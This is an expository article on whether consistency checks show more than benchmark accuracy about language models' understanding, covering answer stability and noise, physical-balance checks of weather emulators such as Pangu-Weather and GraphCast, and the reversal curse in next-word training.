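# Consistency Checks and Benchmark Accuracy as Evidence That Language Models Understand

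## What does a consistency check measure that an accuracy score does not?

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can answer questions as a result. Researchers mostly grade such models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, by reporting the share of answers that match a key. They can also run a consistency check, which compares the model's answers with each other. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked it whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 tries, and in one of them gave the sound reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. They separately asked whether the Salar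 de Arizaro lies south of the Ajay River. It answered no in 126 of 200 tries, in one case because "south of" means little for places on different continents. Unless the two places share a latitude, one must lie south of the other, so answering no to both questions is an error that researchers can detect without an answer key.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly, with each question in one wording. A consistency check (some papers say "consistency probe") tests whether a model's answers to related questions fit together, whether or not anyone knows the right answers. The simplest checks test an invariance, meaning that the answer should stay the same when the question changes in a way that does not matter, such as the order of the two numbers in a sum. In the river question, however, swapping the two places should reverse the answer.

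### Why a contradiction proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave a definition that covers both cases. A check pairs a relation P among questions with a relation Q that must hold among their true answers whenever P holds among the questions. A model f is consistent with respect to the check if, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

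In their example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the cup without doing so. Anyone could have caught a model breaking that rule in 2023, three years before the tournament.

Q holds among the true answers, so if all the model's answers were true, Q would hold among them too. When Q fails, at least one answer is wrong, though the check does not show which. A model that was right on every possible question would therefore pass every valid check. Inconsistency is a kind of error that people can detect by comparing the model's answers with each other, without an answer key.

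*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) concedes that consistency checks would be redundant for a model with perfect accuracy, since such a model would also be consistent, but replies that the models it studies are far from perfect on realistic tasks. A benchmark also includes only a few hundred of all possible questions, so a model could score 100% on it and still contradict itself on closely related questions.

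Leela Chess Zero, a chess program, plays better than any human. No human could grade its evaluations one at a time, but a consistency check can still reveal errors in them. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions that had no pawns and no castling, so the orientation of the board could not matter. On a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

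The proof depends on each question having a single right answer. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, built number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one of their rules and with 15 under another. A model that continues with 19 and then, in a separate conversation, states the rule that yields 15 has given two acceptable but inconsistent answers. GPT-4's rule and continuation matched 82% of the time, against about 15% for valid answers picked at random. Anyone designing a consistency check therefore has to rule out ambiguity first. One could even agree with Gemini's second answer that "south of" is a poor question to ask about places on different continents. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out ambiguous pairs, then repeated the test on 2,650 pairs of places that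 were nearly aligned on the map, so that only the direction in question separated them. Their main findings held in all six models they tested.

Contradictions can also give a rough count of undetected errors. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a way to grade models on questions too hard for people to mark, in which an answer stands until a critic proves it wrong. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, a judge model found 160 (4.2%) incompatible, and at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and 0.0% to 0.4% for pairs of leading models. This count is only a minimum, since two models trained on similar text can give the same wrong answer.

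### How much an accuracy score leaves open

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 80 right each time. Its score is the same, but the 20 errors may fall on the same questions or on different ones.

| Where the 20 errors in each wording fall | Questions that change between right and wrong | Questions right in both wordings |
|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 questions | 0 | 80 |
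| Independently of each other | about 32 | about 64 |
| On 20 different questions each time | 40 | 60 |

The middle row comes from multiplying probabilities. Each question has a 0.8 × 0.2 chance of changing from right to wrong, and the same chance of changing from wrong to right. The last column is joint accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every version. Papers also call this "family consistency" or "strict accuracy".

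A real model's accuracy can stay the same while its results on individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's result on the original wording of a question with its most common result across several wordings. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, scored 16.9% on the factual benchmark TruthfulQA by either measure, but the two results differed on 23% of the questions. Some of these differences were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the study graded separately. In the rest, the model gained as many right answers as it lost.

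High accuracy on each version of a set of questions narrows the possible range of joint accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every version, but does not determine it. Suppose there are five versions of every question and a model gets 98% right in each version. If it misses the same 2% every time, its joint accuracy is 98%. If it misses a different 2% each time, the misses add up to 10% and joint accuracy is 90%. If the errors are independent, joint accuracy is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. In general, for k versions with accuracy a in each, joint accuracy is at most a and at least 1 − k(1 − a), or zero if that is negative.

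The independent case, aᵏ, is close to the bottom of the range because rare, random errors seldom fall on the same question. A joint accuracy well above aᵏ therefore means that the model's errors cluster on particular questions, as one would expect if there were specific things it did not know, however it was asked. A figure near aᵏ suggests that errors are scattered over questions the model usually gets right. Joint accuracy can fall but not rise as researchers add versions, so 90% over five versions is a better result than 90% over two.

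### Consistent and useless

A model that answers "yes" to everything passes every invariance check, because its answer stays the same however the question is worded, but it is worthless. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) accidentally produced such a model. They trained Electra-small, an early and small language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and it ended up answering "equivalent" for every pair. Its answers were 100% consistent when they swapped the order of the sentences or changed the punctuation of the labels in front of them. Its accuracy was 68.4%, because about that share of the pairs were equivalent.

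Checks that require two answers to differ catch the always-yes model, because it would answer yes both when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat and when asked the reverse. A model that gives the wrong answer to every yes/no question would pass that check, but it would fail one based on the rule that "A and B" can be true only if A is true. When A is true and B is false, it would answer no to A and yes to "A and B". More varied checks leave fewer ways of being consistently wrong, but they can't rule out all of them, because false answers that are consistent with each other pass any consistency check.

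*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which compares a model's answers across languages, points out that a model may have learned the same correct answer separately in each language, in which case the agreement is not evidence of a link between them. A shared wrong answer is better evidence of a link, since the same mistake is unlikely to occur by chance in both bodies of training text. The model in the study was more consistent where it was correct, so some of its consistency probably only reflected its accuracy.

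### Repeated answers and the noise level

*Consistency in Language Models*, a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), found that the field has no settled meaning for "consistency". The word often means answer stability, where the model gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. It can also mean invariance, where the model gives the same answer to equivalent questions, or logical compatibility, where its answers to different questions could all be true together. A model can easily be consistent in one sense and not in another. The always-yes model, for example, is perfectly stable and invariant but contradicts itself about the river.

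Answer stability matters to every other check because it shows how often outcomes change when the question stays the same. If a model has a chance p of getting a question right on any one try, two tries at the same question will have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). With p = 0.8 for every question, that is 32 questions in 100, the same number as in the middle row of the table. A researcher who found 32 changes between two wordings of such a test would therefore have no evidence that the wording made a difference.

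Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the total variance of a model's results into the variance between questions, some being harder than others, and the average variance within a question, which Wang calls prediction noise. For right-or-wrong grading, the variance within a question is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering it correctly. This is exactly half the chance that two tries disagree. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger part.

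Much of the noise is deliberate, because models pick each next piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely piece, so repeats should be identical. They sometimes differ because servers process requests in batches, and the batch affects the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of models, cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. When the company used software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 texts were identical.

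Differently worded responses can give the same answer, so consistency is easier to measure on multiple-choice tests. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each question from a general-knowledge benchmark ten times, and counted an answer as stable if at least nine tries agreed. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, was stable on 53% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 11% at 1.0. Its accuracy at the lower temperature was 59%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points across the ten runs, so the accuracy score did not show how often individual answers changed. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B was stable on 94% to 98% of questions, depending on temperature. At 0.3, it gave stable but wrong answers to 18% of questions.

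Even large models are inconsistent on harder tasks. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) reports four runs of GPT-5.1, working with tools, on 200 questions about a scientific simulator. The model was right in some runs and wrong in others on 59% of the questions, while the overall score had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of a set of tasks such as web research and customer service. They score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in three of five runs on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. Only the first agent's users can learn which tasks not to give it. The 15 models were only modestly consistent by this measure,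 and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

Stability can also stay nearly the same while accuracy falls. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, five times each at temperature zero. On the versions that asked for an explanation, the passage cut accuracy from 62% to 49%, but the stability score, which is 1 when all five answers agree, fell only from 0.878 to 0.869. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gave varying answers.

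Variation can be attributed to a change of wording, or of anything else, only if the change produces more variation than repeating the same prompt does. It clearly did in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), where the share of distinct texts from gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero was 0.24 when the prompt was identical and 0.57 when it was altered, though that measure counts any difference in the text as a change. It did not in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which compares answers to questions about bird flu by how close they are in meaning. GPT-5's answers to one repeated prompt were less alike (0.932 on average) than its answers to reworded prompts (0.962), and Gemini 3 Flash showed no detectable difference. Anyone who had tested only the reworded prompts would have wrongly attributed the variation to the wording.

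To allow for noise, Arcuschin and colleagues asked every question ten times. They flagged a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. For the eight models with the lowest rates of flagged pairs, they then drew 100 answers per question. On average, 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria, so roughly a quarter of the pairs that had passed a strict filter were noise, or close to it.

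### What "understanding" could mean

In an early version of the argument from these checks to understanding, Jang and colleagues said that a model that truly understands language should treat inputs with the same meaning alike. How much a failure counts against a model depends on what "understanding" means. It can mean being able to use what one knows reliably whenever it is needed, and unstable answers bear most directly on this sense. It can mean grasping how facts connect, so that someone who knows that the river is north of the salt flat also knows that the salt flat is south of the river. Or it can mean having an internal model of the subject, something like a map that could supply both answers. This last sense is the hardest to test from answers alone, because a system might have such a map and not always use it, or might give matching answers without one.

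## What did weather emulators show about forecast skill without physical consistency?

Known physical relations connect the wind, pressure and temperature in a weather forecast at any one time, so a meteorologist can find an error by checking them against each other, days before the weather arrives. These checks became important when weather emulators began to match the best physics-based forecasts on the usual error scores.

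A weather emulator is a neural network that forecasts from patterns in past data, without solving the equations of physics. Most emulators learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. In training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later, usually six. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all grid points and variables. This average includes no check on whether the predicted wind fits the predicted pressure. To forecast ten days ahead in six-hour steps, the network runs forty times, using each output as the next input.

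### Why training favours blurred weather

Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 hectopascals (hPa) at one of two places, with equal probability. A forecast that puts the whole storm in one place is perfect half the time and wrong by 20 hPa at both places the other half. Its squared error is then 20² + 20² = 800, so its expected squared error is 400. A forecast of a 10 hPa dip at both places describes an outcome that cannot happen, but its squared error is always 10² + 10² = 200, half the expected error of the first forecast.

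Meteorologists use the term "double penalty" for counting a misplaced storm as two errors, one where it was forecast and one where it occurred. In general, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the weather that could follow. This average gets smoother the further ahead the forecast is, because the possible outcomes differ more. Pangu-Weather, an emulator from the Chinese company Huawei, minimises absolute error instead, which favours the median. If a storm is equally likely to hit any one of four places, the median forecast for each place is no storm.

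*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten emulators with very different designs, in which all those trained on squared error lost energy at the finest scales. It also cites an experiment in which other researchers changed only the error measure used to train GraphCast, Google DeepMind's emulator. The finest detail GraphCast could reproduce improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, so the original error measure had caused most of the blur.

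Another problem, besides blurring, is that the usual error measure adds up the errors in each variable separately, as Fan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning More Physically Realistic Dynamics in Machine-Learning Based Weather Forecasting with Latent-Space Constraints*. For example, a forecast storm whose pressure dip and winds are both slightly too weak can get the same score as one with too deep a dip and too little wind, even though the first is physically possible and the second may not be. According to Fan and colleagues, training emulators to produce a range of possible forecasts reduces blurring but doesn't ensure that the variables agree with each other.

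### Three checks on a forecast

Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure. The Coriolis force, an effect of the Earth's rotation, nearly cancels the push from high pressure to low. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance, and it lets them calculate the wind from the pressure field:

u_g = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y,  v_g = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x.

Here u_g and v_g are the eastward and northward wind. Φ, the geopotential, is the height of a surface of constant pressure multiplied by gravity, and the two derivatives are its slopes towards the north and east. In f = 2Ω sin φ, Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation and φ is the latitude. This wind blows at right angles to the slope of the pressure surface, and faster where the slope is steeper. To check a forecast, researchers calculate this wind from the forecast's geopotential and compare it with the wind in the same forecast.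 The difference is the ageostrophic wind. The real atmosphere always has some, especially around storms, where it accompanies the rising air that produces rain. A realistic forecast should therefore have about as much of it as the reference data.

Hydrostatic balance connects pressure with temperature in a column of air. Pressure falls with height because there is less air above to support. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm layer between two pressure levels is thicker than a cold one:

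Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R T̄ᵥ ln(850/500).

The left side of the equation is the difference in geopotential between the 500 hPa and 850 hPa levels, which are about 5.5 km and 1.5 km up. T̄ᵥ is the mean temperature of the layer with a small correction for moisture, and R is the gas constant for dry air. One extra degree makes the layer about 15.5 metres thicker. A forecast that warms the layer without thickening it breaks the balance, and the difference between the two sides measures the size of the imbalance.

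The third check concerns the total mass of dry air, which stays practically constant over ten days. Surface pressure is the weight of the air above each unit of area, so the total is

M = Σ A (pₛ/g − W),

where A is the area of a grid cell, pₛ its surface pressure, g gravity and W the mass of water vapour above each unit of area. Researchers fit a straight line to M over the length of the forecast. Any slope means that the model is creating or destroying air. Water and energy do enter and leave the atmosphere, so for those the check compares the forecast's trend with the trend in the reference data.

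### What the checks found

*On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023; journal version 2024) described the problem early, and several later studies start from it. Bonavita, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), compared Pangu-Weather with ERA5 and with ECMWF's physics-based model. The two models had about equal error scores for the first three days, and Pangu-Weather was slightly ahead from then until day ten. But its ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind was too low and fell further as the forecast went on, while the physics-based model's ratio stayed close to ERA5's. Pangu-Weather's winds also implied vertical motion about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at the same nominal resolution. For Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 986 hPa five and a half days ahead,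 while the physics-based model forecast 957 hPa and the actual pressure was 944 hPa.

Bonavita concluded that Pangu-Weather's advantage on error scores came at least partly from these faults. But the wind-balance figures cover only one emulator and three days in September 2023.

Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026) used the larger sample in *PhysMetrics.Weather*. They checked ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020 by three emulators (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi) and by HRES, ECMWF's physics-based model. They also checked NeuralGCM, a hybrid of neural networks and a conventional physics solver. For the two balances, they report excess imbalance, the typical imbalance in the forecast minus that in ERA5.

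| At 240 hours | HRES | NeuralGCM | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air drift (% per day) | +0.0003 | −0.0001 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | – |
| Water drift (% per day) | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.27 | +0.18 | – |
| Energy drift (% per day) | −0.010 | +0.003 | −0.018 | −0.002 | – |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | +0.17 | −0.50 | +1.76 | +2.08 | +28.79 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.67 | −11.92 | −12.26 | −19.45 | −33.63 |
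| Effective resolution (km) | 112 | 315 | 505 | 1,127 | 3,128 |

Effective resolution is the wavelength below which a forecast's winds have less than half the energy they have in ERA5, so a higher figure means more blur. FuXi has no drift figures because the forecast archive did not include its humidity data.

Some emulators pass some of the checks, and HRES, the physics-based model, fails some. GraphCast loses roughly 160 billion tonnes of air a day, which adds up to only 0.03% of the atmosphere over the whole forecast. Pangu-Weather has a more serious error, losing nearly 3% of the atmosphere's water in ten days. HRES also loses water, and its energy drifts more than GraphCast's does. NeuralGCM's almost perfect score on dry air is weak evidence, because the archive lacked its surface pressure and Kasteleyn and colleagues had to use ERA5's instead. On geostrophic balance, Pangu-Weather and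 GraphCast stay within about 2 m/s of the reference, while FuXi is off by 29 m/s.

Bonavita found too little ageostrophic wind in Pangu-Weather, while Kasteleyn and colleagues found slightly too much. Bonavita compared average wind speeds at latitudes above 20°. Kasteleyn and colleagues squared the differences before averaging, which gives more weight to large ones. They also included latitudes down to 10°, where a small error in the pressure field produces a large error in the calculated wind. Either choice could explain the disagreement.

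Pangu-Weather's daily error scores were a poor guide to the physical consistency of its forecasts. Kasteleyn and colleagues compared the model's error on each day of 2020 with its imbalance on the same day. Errors in temperature and in the height of the 500 hPa surface accounted for at most 5% of the variation in geostrophic imbalance and at most about 2% of the variation in hydrostatic imbalance. This comparison covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether more accurate models tend to be more consistent.

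### How a blurred forecast passes a balance check

Every figure in the table's hydrostatic row is negative, which means every model came closer to exact balance than the reference data did. If a check ranked the four models tested with the full formula only by how small their imbalances were, GraphCast, the most blurred of the four, would come first and HRES last.

Kasteleyn and colleagues suggest that smoothing is the cause. The hydrostatic equation is almost exactly linear, so the imbalance of an average is the average of the imbalances. If the layer is slightly too thick for its temperature in one possible future and too thin by the same amount in another, the average of the two has no imbalance. The geostrophic equations are linear too. An emulator that produces roughly an average of possible weather can therefore look better balanced than any real weather because of the averaging, not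 because it has learned better how temperature and pressure are related.

The table fits this explanation. Ranking the five models by effective resolution gives the same order as ranking them by how far their hydrostatic imbalance falls below ERA5's, and this also holds at five days. But most of ERA5's imbalance comes from interpolation between levels and from the way ERA5 takes in observations, so part of what the emulators smooth away is not weather. NeuralGCM's imbalance is also well below ERA5's, even though it keeps all the detail that its coarser grid allows. The shortfalls are also small; GraphCast's is equivalent to 2 metres in a layer more than 4 km thick.

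A fairer test blurs the reference data as much as the forecast before comparing them. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, did this for single forecast steps of 6 or 24 hours from GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and a smaller emulator called ArchesWeather. Before smoothing, GraphCast and Aurora looked slightly closer to geostrophic balance than ERA5, and ArchesWeather, which has a coarser grid, looked much closer. Most of the difference disappeared when they smoothed ERA5 to match the forecasts. At the scales these emulators reproduce, wind and pressure therefore fit together about as well as they do in the data, at least for the first step. Beylich and colleagues also converted the networks' intermediate states into weather maps. Large-scale patterns were close to balance from the earliest layers onwards, and smaller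 ones came closer to it layer by layer. This suggests that large-scale balance is part of how the networks build a forecast rather than a correction applied at the end.

An emulator can also be trained to have low imbalance. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance to Improve Global ML Weather Prediction*, continued training a small emulator with a penalty for hydrostatic imbalance. With the strictest penalty, imbalance in the lowest layers fell below 0.05°C during a forecast, against about 0.2°C in full-resolution ERA5 data. Like the blurred emulators, this one was more balanced than ERA5, but its longer forecasts had improved. The penalty increased some single-step errors, yet from about day seven the emulator predicted the heights of pressure surfaces better than the original version did. At 850 hPa, it took about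 a day longer to reach the same level of error.

In a forecast of Hurricane Irma ten days ahead, the original emulator put a patch of strong wind northwest of the eye, where the pressure gradient was too weak to drive it. A meteorologist could have spotted this error from the forecast alone. The version trained with the penalty largely avoided it.

### Disturbing an emulator

An emulator might produce balanced forecasts only because they resemble ordinary weather, which is balanced. A harder test is to start it from an artificial state and see whether it responds as the atmosphere would. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) ran four such experiments on Pangu-Weather, starting from seasonal averages that are smoother than any single day in its training data. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing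 in the training prevents that.

One experiment lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface by up to 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the wind and temperature unchanged. This state is badly out of balance, because winds should circle a dip in pressure. After one hour, air in the emulator's forecast was flowing into the dip at about 5 m/s. After three hours, the flow had reached 10 m/s and turned clockwise, as expected from the Coriolis force. After six hours, it ran nearly parallel to the height contours, close to geostrophic balance, and the dip had partly filled. At the equator, where the Coriolis force vanishes, the wind turned more slowly.

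In another experiment, Hakim and Masanam added weak low-pressure systems to the subtropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not grow, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. When they removed all the water vapour, a system that had grown into a strong storm decayed instead. These results agree with what meteorologists know about hurricanes.

These results are hard to explain if Pangu-Weather only matches whole weather maps to similar ones in its training data. However, the agreement is qualitative, and Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Their findings are also compatible with Bonavita's, because an emulator can respond to a disturbance in the right direction and in the right order and still make its storms too weak.

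Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, disturbed four emulators in a different way. They ran each one for 30 days, long enough that its forecast no longer matched the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced its temperatures with the true values every six hours and let the emulator predict everything else. If a network has learned how temperature is related to wind, correcting its temperatures should also reduce its wind errors. By their measure, errors in the east–west wind fell by 42% in Prithvi WxC, 39% in Aurora and 18% in FourCastNet V2.

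GraphCast did worst. Replacing its temperatures with the true ones made its tropical winds less accurate and raised its error in the height of the 500 hPa surface at 14° north by 162%. When Diggikar and colleagues first replaced the temperatures at all 37 of its levels, it produced a wind of 1,895 m/s near the South Pole, several times the speed of sound. Excluding the top 11 levels from the replacement prevented this.

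GraphCast had stayed fairly close to the reference on geostrophic balance in the ten-day forecasts, so a good result on undisturbed output did not predict a good response to a correction. This does not prove that GraphCast lacks the relation, because the experiment may have measured how easily unfamiliar inputs disrupt the network. True temperatures combined with month-old wind errors make a state unlike anything in its training data, and its public version is set up for forecasts of at most ten days.

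### How far the comparison with language models goes

Like a language model's benchmark accuracy, a weather emulator's error score does not depend on whether its outputs are consistent with one another. But when outputs conflict, the cause may differ between the two kinds of model. An emulator that produces a single forecast blurs it because it averages over many possible futures, whereas a language model usually picks one continuation. In this respect, a language model is more like the emulators that generate a range of sharp forecasts. Fan and colleagues note that less blur does not guarantee consistency in those emulators.

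A balance check also differs from most checks on language models because it compares variables within one output rather than separate answers. Random variation between answers complicates the language model checks, but it hardly arises with an emulator like Pangu-Weather, which gives a single forecast for each starting state.

A balance check also relies on a physical law that the training data very nearly obey, so an emulator that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have no excess imbalance. But human writing contains contradictions, so a language model that reproduced it perfectly would contradict itself too. Few relations between answers are as strict as a conservation law, and the laws of probability are probably the nearest counterpart.

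The lesson from smoothing applies better to language models. Just as a blurred forecast can look well balanced, a language model that answered "it depends" to every question would rarely contradict itself. Meteorologists avoid mistaking blur for balance by measuring how much detail a forecast keeps, and by blurring the reference data to match before they compare the two. Evaluators of language models could similarly report how often a model gives a definite answer alongside how often its answers agree with each other, and compare only models that give definite answers at similar rates.

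## Why can a model know that A is B and not that B is A?

A language model can give a fact when asked in one direction and miss it in the other. In March 2024, GPT-4 correctly gave the line of the US national anthem that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there". But when asked which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it gave the line about the rockets' red glare instead of "Gave proof through the night". *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate the "reversal curse", a model's failure to retrieve a fact in the opposite order to the one it learned.

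### Facts about people who do not exist

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the problem its name. Researchers rarely know which order the training text used for a real fact, so Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions and paired them at random to create fictional facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, by continuing its training on 3,600 short documents of this kind.

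The name always came before the description for one group of 30 people, and after it for another 30. Facts about a further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Every fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

When the training text put the description before the name, GPT-3-175B, the largest version of GPT-3, gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the text put the name first, the model gave the right description for a name 50.0% of the time and the right name for a description 0.0% of the time. The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

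A model that scores zero could still have partial knowledge if it rated the right name as a little more likely than the others, but not likely enough to produce it. Berglund and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of the right name, given the description, with that of a random name from the same data. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and detected no difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the right name was slightly less likely, on average, than the random one.

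Training the smallest GPT-3 model on 40,000 documents instead of 3,600 made no difference, and Meta's Llama-7b failed in the same way.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its ordinary training. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. For each of the 1,573 child-parent pairs that GPT-4 had supplied, they then gave it the parent and asked for a child. It named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though they counted one correct answer in ten tries as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him as her son.

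The GPT-4 result is only indirect evidence for the reversal curse, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the model's training text contained. The explanation requires that people write "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" much more often than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". That is plausible, but Berglund and colleagues could not check it. GPT-4 was also trained to protect people's privacy, which may have made it decline some questions. Llama-1 models without any such training showed the same gap, so privacy training can't be the whole explanation.

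### What next-word training rewards

For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, next-word training makes each piece more likely given the pieces before it, by adjusting the network to increase

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

When a model trains on the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", it first predicts the name, with no text before it. It later predicts the title with the name in context, and training makes the title more likely to follow the name. The model never predicts the name with the title in context. A link from the title back to the name would not improve any of its predictions for this sentence, so training on the sentence does not favor creating one.

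Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's internal representation of A to include information about B. It would make sense to also add information about A to the representation of B, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. After training on facts in one direction, the block of weights that leads from A to B contains the facts, while the block that would lead from B to A is exactly zero. The model therefore rates the right answer to a reversed question no higher than any wrong one. Berglund and colleagues had measured the same effect in GPT-3.

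One could object that a good learner would pick up the general pattern. People often state a fact in both orders, so reading "A is B" should make "B is A" more likely. Berglund and colleagues agree, and describe the curse as a failure to learn this pattern from the many examples in ordinary text. The 30 invented people who appeared in both orders were meant to help with exactly this, and didn't. (People also recall many sequences less easily backwards, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human failure as complete as this one.)

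However, a model should not learn to swap the two ends of every sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal needs the inverse relation. "Mary is Tom's mother" becomes "Tom is Mary's son", and a model that inferred that Tom is Mary's mother would be worse than one that inferred nothing.

### The same fact in the prompt

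The models that fail at reversal can do the logic it requires. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples, and asked for it in the other direction, the smallest GPT-3 model was right at least 96.7% of the time and the larger ones were always right.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison more systematic. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the whole celebrity dataset or put the whole dataset in its prompt. They gave the model a description and checked which of four names it rated most likely. It was right nearly every time with the data in its prompt but almost never after fine-tuning, although guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always gave higher ratings to names that had come last in its training sentences, whatever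 the description.

The model could therefore infer the name from the description when the facts were in the prompt, but not when it had to rely on knowledge stored in its weights during training.

Fine-tuned models don't always fail completely. Lampinen and colleagues also built a web of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone gave some success on reversed questions, though less than putting the facts in the prompt did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model inferred these answers from other facts it had learned, instead of reversing the original statement. A model trained on "birds include eagles" might conclude that "eagles are a type of bird" because it has also read that eagles have wings.

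Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open models on the celebrity data and found that the failure depended on how the question was asked. After training on name-first sentences, the models almost never produced the name for a given description (0.3% to 3.9%), but they picked the right name from four options 65% to 78% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the models grasp that A and B are the same person but struggle to recall facts backwards.

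The result doesn't require a stored link from description to name, though. When the names are given as options, a model can recall the description that belongs to each and pick the one that matches, using only the direction it learned. Lin and colleagues' other results support this reading. After training on description-first sentences, the same models could name the person without any options 85% to 94% of the time, but scored 22% to 31% on the multiple-choice version, about what guessing would give. Lin and colleagues asked some of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, and the models usually started from a name. After description-first training, a model can't recall the description from the name, so starting from a name made the models fail a question they could otherwise answer.

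### Training in both directions

If the training never rewards predicting A from B, an obvious remedy is to change the training so that it does. Golovneva and colleagues, at Meta, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. When names are kept whole, a reversed sentence about Tom Cruise's birth starts with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to" and ends with "born was Cruise". The model still predicts from left to right, but in the reversed text the mother's name comes before the son's.

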